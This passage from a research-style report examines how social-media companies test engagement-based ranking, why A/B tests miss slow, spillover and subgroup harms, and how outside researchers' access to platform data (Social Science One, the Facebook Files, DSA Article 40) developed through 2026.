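However, broad surveys can miss the effects of individual changes. A Facebook document from 2020 described measures of how people felt about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, two platforms said they used satisfaction surveys to judge changes, and there was agreement that most ranking changes affected the answers too little to detect. A company that waits for statistically clear results will often have them for engagement but seldom for satisfaction, so it tends to base its decisions on engagement.

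Short tests work better for narrower questions. They can detect a change in harmful content, for example, if the company counts that content. In 2020 Facebook ran a 15-day test in which it ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### A model of people who can't stop scrolling

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to show how engagement could mislead even a company that cared only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

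In the model, each user has two ways of making decisions. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead and is guided by what the person wants from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's satisfaction as the user's welfare.

The user looks at items one at a time. With probability p, an item triggers system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

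A visit therefore has two parts. During the first, the user is getting what they came for. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. The user has then had enough but carries on until an item fails to hook system 1. This second part lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives:

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

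items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The table gives invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly harder to leave | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Much harder to leave | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
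| More interesting | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 19 |

The last two feeds both produce visits of about 19 items, so an A/B test that measured only visit length would score them equally, even though users get 19 times as much from the interesting feed as from the one that is hard to leave.

If p rises above about 0.91, a visit is no longer worth making and the user quits. Visits are longest just below that value, so engineers who kept raising p would see engagement climb steadily and then fall to nothing, without visits getting shorter first. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that makes visits longest leaves the user with no net benefit.

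Items that are hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that in the same example each increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.04 to v. As p increases from 0 to 0.5, welfare rises from 10 to 11, but at p = 0.9 it is down to 4.6, even though visits keep getting longer. Ranking by engagement would therefore help users up to a point and then hurt them.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out which side of that point it is on. It could ask people to rate their visits and check whether they rate long ones worse, or ask how long they had meant to stay. It could count how many people visit, since a compulsive feed may drive some away while keeping the rest for longer. It could also interrupt the feed to suggest a break. People who are still enjoying the feed will continue, and those who kept scrolling without enjoying it will have a chance to leave.

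The model shows that this can happen, but not that it did at YouTube or Facebook, because it contains no estimate of p for either site. It also assumes that people can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile, so on average a visit never leaves them worse off than staying away. They are harmed in the model by getting less than a better feed would have given them. The model leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what a person later craves and which could do more damage.

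### Changes that reach both groups

An A/B test measures the difference between two groups, so it can't detect a change that affects both equally. The ranking in the first example might cause such a change. Suppose 4 in every 100 posts in people's feeds are hostile when the company launches the new ranking. Publishers notice that hostile posts now do better and write more of them, so the number rises by 0.1 per 100 each week. The company keeps a holdout group on the old ranking, but those users get their posts from the same publishers, so hostile posts increase in their feeds too.

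| Weeks after launch | Measured effect on engagement | Hostile posts per 100, new ranking | Hostile posts per 100, holdout | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.9% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 52 | −1.6% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0 |

The holdout eventually reveals the loss of engagement. It never reveals the rise in hostile posts, which more than double in a year, because the same increase appears on both sides of the subtraction:

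(4 + 0.1 × t) − (4 + 0.1 × t) = 0

This is true for any value of t, so keeping the holdout for ten years wouldn't help. A comparison with the week before launch would show the increase, but it couldn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of, say, an election.

The difference is exactly zero only if both rankings show hostile posts at the same rate. If the new ranking showed them 10% more often, the difference after a year would be 0.9 per 100. Hostile posts in the new feed would have risen by 6.1 per 100, so the test would still miss about 85% of the increase.

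Testing before the launch doesn't show how publishers will adapt, because when only 1% of users have the new ranking, publishers' traffic hardly changes and they have little reason to change what they post. They start adapting after the company has decided to launch, and by then the holdout group sees those posts too.

The evidence that this happened at Facebook comes from people who said they had adapted, including the Polish party that blamed the algorithm for its turn to negative posts. No one has published an estimate of how much hostile material such decisions added to the site, and Facebook couldn't have got one from tests that compared users with other users. It's plausible that the same thing happened at YouTube, since people who had made misleading thumbnails to win clicks had just as much reason to adapt to watch time, but no one has published a measurement of that either.

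Ravi Iyer spent more than four years working to improve Facebook's effects on society. In *What Can We Learn From the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election*, he and a colleague describe the incentive to produce divisive content as perhaps the most robust criticism of social media. They point out that the experiments on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 election did not squarely address this criticism.

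A company could measure how publishers adapt by changing the ranking in randomly chosen countries and leaving it unchanged in others. The results would be imprecise because there are few countries and they differ in many ways. Facebook used a different balance in 11 countries in 2018, but this was not such a test because it doesn't seem to have chosen them at random.

Users can also carry an effect from one group to the other. Suppose Ana has the new ranking, which shows her more arguments, and she starts writing angry comments. Her friend Ben is in the holdout but reads them too. If the company assigns people individually, Ana's friends are spread across both groups in about the same proportions as everyone else, so people in both groups read her comments about equally often. The company can detect that the new ranking makes people like Ana write more angry comments, but not what reading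 them does to people like Ben, because the comparison group has also read them.

Facebook had reason to know about these effects, since it used downstream MSI to predict some of them. The long tests of chronological feeds that Cunningham and colleagues describe measured effects only on the viewers, not on their friends or the people who made the posts. Such effects probably distorted Facebook's tests, but the size of the distortion is unknown.

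The recommender can link the groups even if their members never meet, because it usually learns from everyone's behaviour. If people in one group start watching a certain kind of video, it may begin to recommend that kind to the other group. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) raise this problem with their own experiment on a Chinese video app. They argue that it would have made the two groups more alike, so the true effect was at least as large as the one they measured. The same could have happened in YouTube's tests unless its engineers trained a separate model for each group.

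### A few people in a large average

Suppose a new ranking seriously harms one user in 1,000, lowering that person's well-being by a full standard deviation, and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average falls by 0.001 standard deviations. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people a test needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

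Reliably detecting a difference of 0.001 takes 16 million people in each group. If Facebook split its 2018 survey of 100,000 people evenly, the smallest difference it could reliably have detected was about 0.018, which is 18 times larger. The survey's finding of no difference is therefore compatible with serious harm to one user in 1,000, or two million people on a site with two billion users, though it is not evidence that such harm occurred.

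Such harm is easier to find by studying the people most likely to suffer it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change for all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Several platforms at their workshop said they often saw large differences between countries, between age groups, and between frequent and occasional users. Facebook's loss of daily users in India was a difference of this kind. Other platforms had found that most changes affected all groups in about the same proportion.

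YouTube has looked at its most exposed viewers at least once, in a 2021 paper describing a recommender change meant to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user. The paper doesn't show that ranking by watch time had harmed those users. The new objectives could plausibly have harmed a small share of users at both companies, and the companies' known tests of those objectives could easily have missed it.

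A company that checks 20 subgroups by the usual statistical standard should expect about one false alarm even if the change it tested did nothing. It also has to choose the right measure. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had not reduced the share of people who reported bullying, but that the bullying they reported was less severe. If severity had risen instead, a test that only counted victims would have missed it.

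### Companies that tested for longer

Companies have measured slow effects when they wanted to, and many of the known examples concern advertising. A search page with more advertisements earns more in a short test because people have more to click on. Over several months, though, people may learn to ignore the advertisements, which Google calls "ads blindness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the company measured this change.

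The main difficulty was separating what people had learned from the immediate effect of seeing more advertisements. Google therefore showed two groups different versions of the page, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same version. If one group still clicked less often, the difference had to come from what its members had seen before.

This method gives no result until the end, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it picked new people who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. It compared them with people who had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, so any difference between them again came from past experience. (Google tracked browser cookies, which are not quite the same as people.)

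When Google tested ten changes this way, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off, so a real slow effect may not follow a straight line like the one in the invented example. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the shift mainly to the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked on. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reported that both users and the business benefited.

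Hohnhold and colleagues describe such studies as expensive and a lot of work. They also warn that an experiment on users can't capture how advertisers or publishers react. Google had a commercial reason to pay for the studies because it loses money when people learn to ignore advertisements, but it may lose none when a YouTube viewer comes to believe in a false cancer cure.

Other companies have run long tests too. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn studied changes in its members' behaviour over time when it put more or fewer advertisements in their feeds. Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a holdout group of users who get none of the changes, so that it can measure their combined effect. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, reports that researchers "stumbled upon" this holdout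 and used it for a nine-year experiment on advertising, which shows that Facebook could keep a group of users separate for that long.

Facebook's parent company has also changed how Instagram chooses notifications. Instagram used to favour those that people were likely to click. But someone who opens the app every morning may click on a morning notification and would have opened the app anyway. Instagram's engineers built a model to estimate how much difference each notification would make. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, which is good evidence that many of the old ones were unnecessary, even by the company's own measure.

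In their experiment, Luo and colleagues followed users of one of China's largest short-video apps for two months after a campaign that lasted about a week. To persuade people to go to bed, the company recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers that it was late. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the app gave these videos a small ranking bonus for a randomly chosen 10% of users, until each user had received one reminder. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from this group and 100,000 from the rest.

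About 18% of the people in the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The group's use of the app at night rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. For six weeks after the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher, and then the difference faded. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. On their account, the software had rarely shown some people celebrity videos, so it had little information about whether those people liked them. The campaign supplied that information, and the software changed its recommendations. After the campaign, these people got a larger share of videos about games, anime and sport, and a smaller share about news and books. The categories that gained most tended to be those popular with people who already watched celebrity videos. The campaign's change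 to the ranking did not affect live streams, and people watched those as much as before. If people had simply grown fonder of the app, they would probably have watched more live streams too.

Random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers inferred the retraining from its results. Celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations during the campaign. Night use rose by an estimated 93% among people who received a reminder because of the experiment, a very large response to one promoted video under 30 seconds long. Luo and colleagues also expected recommendations to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were too small to rule out chance.

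## 2018 to 2026: who outside the companies could see the data

Google, LinkedIn and Facebook could run their long experiments because they had the users, the records of what each user saw, and control of the software. Outsiders had none of these, and could check a company's claims only if the company gave them data, they collected their own, or an employee leaked some.

Take the claim that Facebook's 2018 formula showed people more hostile political posts than the old formula did. To test it, a researcher would need to know:

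- which posts each person saw, including those they scrolled past without responding;
- who those people were, at least by age, country or political leaning;
- which version of the ranking produced each feed, and when it changed;
- what similar people saw at the same time under a different ranking.

Likes and comments are a poor measure of how many people saw a post. A post with 1,000 angry reactions may have reached 20,000 people or two million.

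| Source of access | What people saw | Who saw it | Ranking version | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Twitter data, until 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public Facebook posts, until 2024 | Mostly no | No | No | No |
| Social Science One's Facebook data, from 2020 | Links only | By age, sex and country | No | No |
| New York University's Ad Observer, from 2020 | Advertisements only | Volunteers | No | No |
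| Documents leaked in 2021 | Summaries | Summaries | In part | In some tests |
| Meta's 2020 election project | Yes, through Meta's staff | Yes, through Meta's staff | In part | Yes |
| EU access to public data, from 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| EU access to internal data, from October 2025 | If approved | If approved | If approved | If approved |

Public posts and the responses to them, the data researchers could get most easily, provided none of the four. This is one reason so many early studies counted comments or used automated accounts to collect recommendations.

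### Data by agreement, 2018 to 2021

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had gathered the data with a personality quiz that also collected information about respondents' friends. Facebook then sharply reduced the data that outside software could collect, which also cut off many researchers.

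In April 2018, two professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, founded Social Science One to give academics safer access to Facebook's data. Facebook would supply the data, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and academics would choose the projects. Facebook took almost two years to deliver the main dataset, and in August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The dataset, released in February 2020, covered about 38 million links and included how many people had seen and clicked each one. Facebook added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what a particular person had read.

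The American figures were wrong because they covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity revealed a political leaning, the New York Times reported in September 2021. Suppose both halves viewed the same number of links, and political sites made up 10% of the views in the half that was covered and 2% in the other. The data would show 10%, when the true figure was 6%.

Fabio Giglietto, at the University of Urbino, noticed an error in the figures Facebook had given researchers because they didn't match a report it had just published on its most viewed posts. Researchers had been using the figures for about a year and a half by then. Facebook apologized and blamed a technical mistake.

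A group at New York University had tried to collect data without depending on Facebook. Its browser extension, Ad Observer, copied the political advertisements that volunteers saw on Facebook and sent them to a public database called the Ad Observatory. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also ended their use of CrowdTangle. Facebook said the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to it, and cited the privacy order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had imposed on the company after Cambridge Analytica. These people were advertisers, whose advertisements were already public. Two days later, an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

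### The Facebook Files

The Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files six weeks after Facebook disabled those accounts. Frances Haugen, who had worked on civic misinformation at the company, had copied tens of thousands of pages from its internal network before she left in May 2021. Any employee could read much of the research in them. She gave the documents to the Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, identified herself on television on October 3, and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Later that month, a group of other news organizations began publishing reports based on the same documents.

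For the first time, outsiders could read what Facebook's own tests had found about MSI, which no official programme had let them do. Social Science One's data contained no test groups. CrowdTangle could show that a post had drawn thousands of comments, but not whether the formula had helped it attract them.

The leak made many documents public at once, so how long each one took to come out depended partly on when one employee decided to act. It also gave outsiders conclusions without the data behind them. They could read that a test had reduced misinformation, but they couldn't rerun the analysis or ask for a result the memo's author had left out.

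### Less public data, 2023 and 2024

Starting in 2021, Twitter let approved academics download up to ten million posts a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access, and researchers who wanted large amounts of data had to pay thousands of dollars a month.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024. Journalists had used it to list the Facebook posts with the most engagement, which were often from right-wing commentators. Meta objected that engagement was a misleading measure of what most people saw. That was a fair criticism, and the replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include view counts. But Meta limited access to academic and nonprofit researchers with approved applications, so most newsrooms lost access.

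Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe these years as a period of shrinking access to data. They add that TikTok's interface for researchers is "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

The closures did less damage to research on the effects of ranking than you would expect from their publicity, because none of this data could have shown what a ranking caused. They mattered more for detection, since someone watching public posts can notice a false story spreading before anyone knows why.

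### Independence by permission

Outsiders have come closest to having all four kinds of information in a project on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the academic side. Stroud and Tucker recruited fellow members of Social Science One, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The first four papers came out in July 2023.

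Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics in its 2020 US election research partnership had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews to judge whether this was true. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with him about what he saw.

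Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. This protected them from one conflict of interest, but it also meant they could not access the data directly. Scholars who work with a platform often become temporary employees, which allows them to handle its raw records. These academics had refused to become employees, so they never had the data on their own computers. They could check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis.

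The academics had the final say on the design of each study, the interpretation of its results and the framing of the paper. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also wouldn't let the academics invent changes to the feed, so they could test a chronological feed but not a less divisive ranking of their own design.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one case that fitted this description. The academics leading one paper had asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta had refused. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data after all, explaining that a different kind was available for another paper in the project. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two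 sides had misunderstood each other. He found the company's researchers eager to help with questions of method.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers by recommending that the academics start with the experiments, which its researchers expected to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed. Wagner thought the evidence was consistent with Meta having made the recommendation for either reason.

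When the papers were ready, Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before publication. Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and the company waited. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought the statement overstated the papers' findings.

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because it had produced "independence by permission". These judgments are compatible because a company that chooses which questions outsiders may ask can influence what the public learns, even if every answer is honest.

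The academics had a comparison group, but readers of the papers still can't tell exactly which ranking it received, because Meta has never published the full list of its 63 break-glass changes to the feed. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a leaked memo from the congressional committee on the Capitol riot describes 12 of them. Jackson helped write the memo. In September 2024, five social scientists complained in a letter to *Science* that one of the studies had failed to account for the changes. Meta arranged no similar partnership for the 2024 election.

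### Article 40

The European Union has tried to make companies legally responsible for giving outsiders access to data, rather than leaving access to the companies' discretion. Its Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking those rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

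Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. They can apply to the platform for public information, such as posts and likes, under paragraph 12, which has been in force since 2023. They can apply to a national regulator for internal data under paragraph 4. They must be studying a "systemic risk" in the EU, a term that covers threats to elections, public health and children, among others.

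The internal route needed a further set of rules, called a delegated act. The Commission adopted it on July 2, 2025 (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, *Time To Deliver*, 2025), and applications opened that October. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, decides whether to approve them. Under the process described in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data if it approves the researcher. The platform can ask for changes to the order, the dispute can go to mediation, and the regulator can withdraw access later.

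On paper, this route could supply all four kinds of information. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* quotes Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, as saying that researchers had never before had access to such data. The data includes what individual users saw and the results of tests on the algorithms. A researcher could in principle request the kind of A/B test results that the public learned about in 2021 only because Haugen leaked them.

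So far the route has produced no data. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened, to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included reported posts and the company's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused it on February 19, 2026, finding that the team had not met five of the seven conditions, including those on proof of their status as researchers, security arrangements and the reasons for wanting each kind of data.

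Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the failure of their application. They sent documents in a language the Irish authority doesn't officially use, and they prepared the application like a grant proposal, although it was a legal request open to challenge in court. They also think a heavy burden of proof is right for data this sensitive. The application failed before the regulator could order TikTok to do anything, so their account doesn't suggest that the company obstructed them.

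Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a lecture by the data researcher Katrin Weller. Weller said that regulators put applicants through several rounds of questions before considering approval. She also said that the catalogues in which platforms must list their internal data are superficial, which makes it hard to know what to ask for.

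Even a successful applicant will depend on the platform to extract the data correctly. Alamercery recommended checking the data against other records, such as court documents and transparency reports. Giglietto caught the error in the Social Science One data this way.

The Commission has got further in enforcing access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that X had approved just under 5% of researchers' data requests. Under the decision, a wait of more than two months is an unlawful delay, and platforms can't use their terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from automatically collecting public posts. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that the access X offered matched a plan that anyone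 could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which promises free access, faster decisions and terms that allow eligible researchers to collect public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, suspects that the company may only want to avoid daily penalties. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, the board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient. X has six months to carry it out, so researchers may get the access they were legally due in 2023 more than three years late. Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join him.

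In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data. Meta made binding commitments on November 30, 2026, but they concern how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The Commission is still investigating whether Meta provides an adequate tool for monitoring elections, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

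### How good the companies' reasons were

Privacy is a strong reason to restrict some of this data. A person's recommendation history can reveal an illness or sexual orientation, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected data under Facebook's rules. But privacy can't explain why companies withhold the weights in a ranking formula, the dates of ranking changes or the average result of an A/B test, because none of these identifies a user. It is also a weak reason to close CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts, or to stop volunteers from sharing the ads they saw.

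The companies also argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Universities vary in how well they protect data, and the Irish regulator found Goanta and Iamnitchi's security plan inadequate. But the argument is hard to take seriously for public posts because, as Weller noted, the platforms regularly sell the same data to paying customers.

Some secrecy about ranking also protects users, because a spammer who knows exactly how the software ranks content can exploit it. This is a better reason to keep a company's current formula secret than to keep secret a formula it stopped using years ago.

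Cost is also a real concern, since someone has to organize the records, answer applications and pay for the computing. Wagner guessed that a project like the 2020 one, but covering several countries, would have needed about four times the money, though he thought Meta could afford it. X charged $60,000 a year, enough to exclude most academics, but that price is weak evidence of X's own costs because a company can charge whatever commercial customers will pay.

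### Whether a company is better off not knowing

Critics could quote Facebook's research in 2021 because the company had studied these harms. A rival that had never studied them would have had no memos to leak. Executives could reasonably conclude that not studying harms was safer, and according to one former executive, YouTube's lawyers had already given staff similar advice.

Facebook became more guarded. In October 2021 it restricted access to some internal discussions of safety and elections, according to the New York Times. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported claims by current and former employees that after the leak, Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division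 since the start of 2022.

Both accounts could be true, because a company can approve many studies and still block the most damaging ones. The number of approvals would be better evidence if Meta had also published how many proposals it rejected and how many it had approved before 2021. The 2020 election project is also ambiguous, because Meta agreed to it before the leak but kept publishing its results afterward.

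In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a suit by most US states, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The states had accused it of designing addictive features and concealing its research on harms to children. A company can avoid the charge of concealment by publishing its research or, more cheaply, by not doing any. But a company that does no research would still face the charge about its design, and would know less about how to fix the product.

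Wagner suggested giving legal protection to platform researchers who share more of what they know. The Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the risks their algorithms create, so in the EU, failing to look for those risks can itself break the law. Each platform still writes its own assessment, and an outside researcher would need the internal test results to find out what the platform left out.

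## 2020 to 2026: experiments on Facebook and X reach different results

Around the 2020 US presidential election, researchers changed the feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months to see whether their political attitudes would change. Outside academics designed the studies in partnership with Meta, whose staff handled the data. The users saw different posts, and in one study they spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Researchers later ran experiments on X without the company's help, and these did change some attitudes.

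### Three months with a different Facebook feed

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with reverse-chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there than users who kept the ranked feeds.

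The experiment's findings about what people saw partly support critics of engagement ranking. On Facebook, people with chronological feeds saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both Facebook and Instagram, they also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's chronological feed removed both engagement ranking and the penalties for low-quality material, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

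None of this significantly changed how far apart people were on political issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics.

Another paper from the project examined reshares, which Facebook staff had suspected of spreading harmful posts. According to the paper's title, reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

The third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the effects of echo chambers on 23,377 people from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Facebook's software gave each user a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by the people who followed them or shared their posts. For half the participants, the researchers lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups on the participant's own side. A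 conservative would see fewer holiday photographs from a conservative cousin as well as fewer conservative news stories. The researchers made this demotion as strong as they could without leaving some people's feeds almost empty.

| Source of the posts people saw | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Same political side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

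On a typical day, people with the altered feed saw 92 posts from their own side, compared with 143 for the others. They didn't spend significantly less time on Facebook, but they were more likely to respond to the like-minded posts they did see. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what they saw, which is about one fewer uncivil post a day.

After the election, Nyhan and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures, including affective polarization, the extremity of people's views and belief in false claims. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and seven were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. They also tested whether particular kinds of people had reacted, such as those with extreme views or little knowledge of politics, and none of those 272 comparisons was significant.

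The study was large enough to rule out a change of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight measures, so it is strong evidence that cutting like-minded posts by a third for three months changes the attitudes of existing Facebook users very little.

The change was modest in some respects, however. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median American user saw, and Facebook was only one of the places where people heard about the election. For ethical reasons, the researchers also chose to reduce people's exposure to their own side rather than increase it. They warned that seeing more like-minded posts could polarize people even if seeing fewer didn't reverse that polarization. They added that their design could not capture the effects of years of earlier Facebook use.

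### An emergency in the middle of the experiment

Facebook didn't leave its ordinary feed alone while the researchers were comparing it with the alternatives. Around the election, the company made the 63 temporary break-glass changes, many of them meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their paper. In September 2024, *Science* published a letter about the omission by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

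The original paper found that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed. A reader could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. To check whether the emergency changes might explain the gap, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta on how often people viewed links to news sites. From November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months.

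A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed be 100, so that the share of the ranked feed was 59.1. If emergency changes had lowered the second figure by 24% for the whole experiment, then without them it would have been:

59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8

If the changes lowered the share of untrustworthy material by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's advantage without them would have been 22% rather than 41%. But the changes could have had this effect on only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they lowered the share by 24% on those days alone, the advantage without them would have been about 32%. Under either assumption, the ranked feed still showed people less untrustworthy material than the chronological feed, so the criticism weakens the finding but does not reverse it.

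Even this calculation treats two different measures as the same. Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with at least two reports against them for misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organization's ratings of news sites. The letter also compares one period with another, so the 24% includes any change in the news itself. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that a surge of election falsehoods could have made this figure smaller than the algorithm's true effect.

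The known dates of the emergency changes only partly fit the letter's explanation. Jackson describes one that demoted posts matching keywords about voter fraud. Facebook switched it off on November 30 and restored it after the Capitol riot of January 6. Another demoted probable hate speech and incitement in proportion to the estimated probability that a post broke the rules, so a post rated 60% likely to break them would lose 60% of its distribution. Facebook dropped that one in early December and also restored it after the riot. Some of the best-documented measures were therefore off for the last few weeks of the experiment, within the period when Bagchi and colleagues found lower exposure. Other measures may account for the difference, but the public doesn't know when most of them were in force.

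Guess and colleagues replied in *Science*. According to Beckwith (2024), in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, they accepted that their comparison feed had changed during the experiment. They said this affected how far the results applied to other times, but not whether the results were valid. They also pointed to passages in their paper that limited its conclusions to the algorithm of that period.

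The reply's defense of the experiment's validity is correct in the technical sense, because random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the chronological feed and whatever Facebook was showing everyone else. But the "feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time", as the reply calls it, was a series of different feeds. The paper left this out, and many readers would have needed to know it to interpret the comparison.

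The letter presents no evidence about attitudes. But if the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment could have understated how the ordinary ranked feed's effect differs from that of a chronological feed. Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment on the same dates, but both of their groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency changes presumably reached both.

### Ranking by what Twitter users said they wanted

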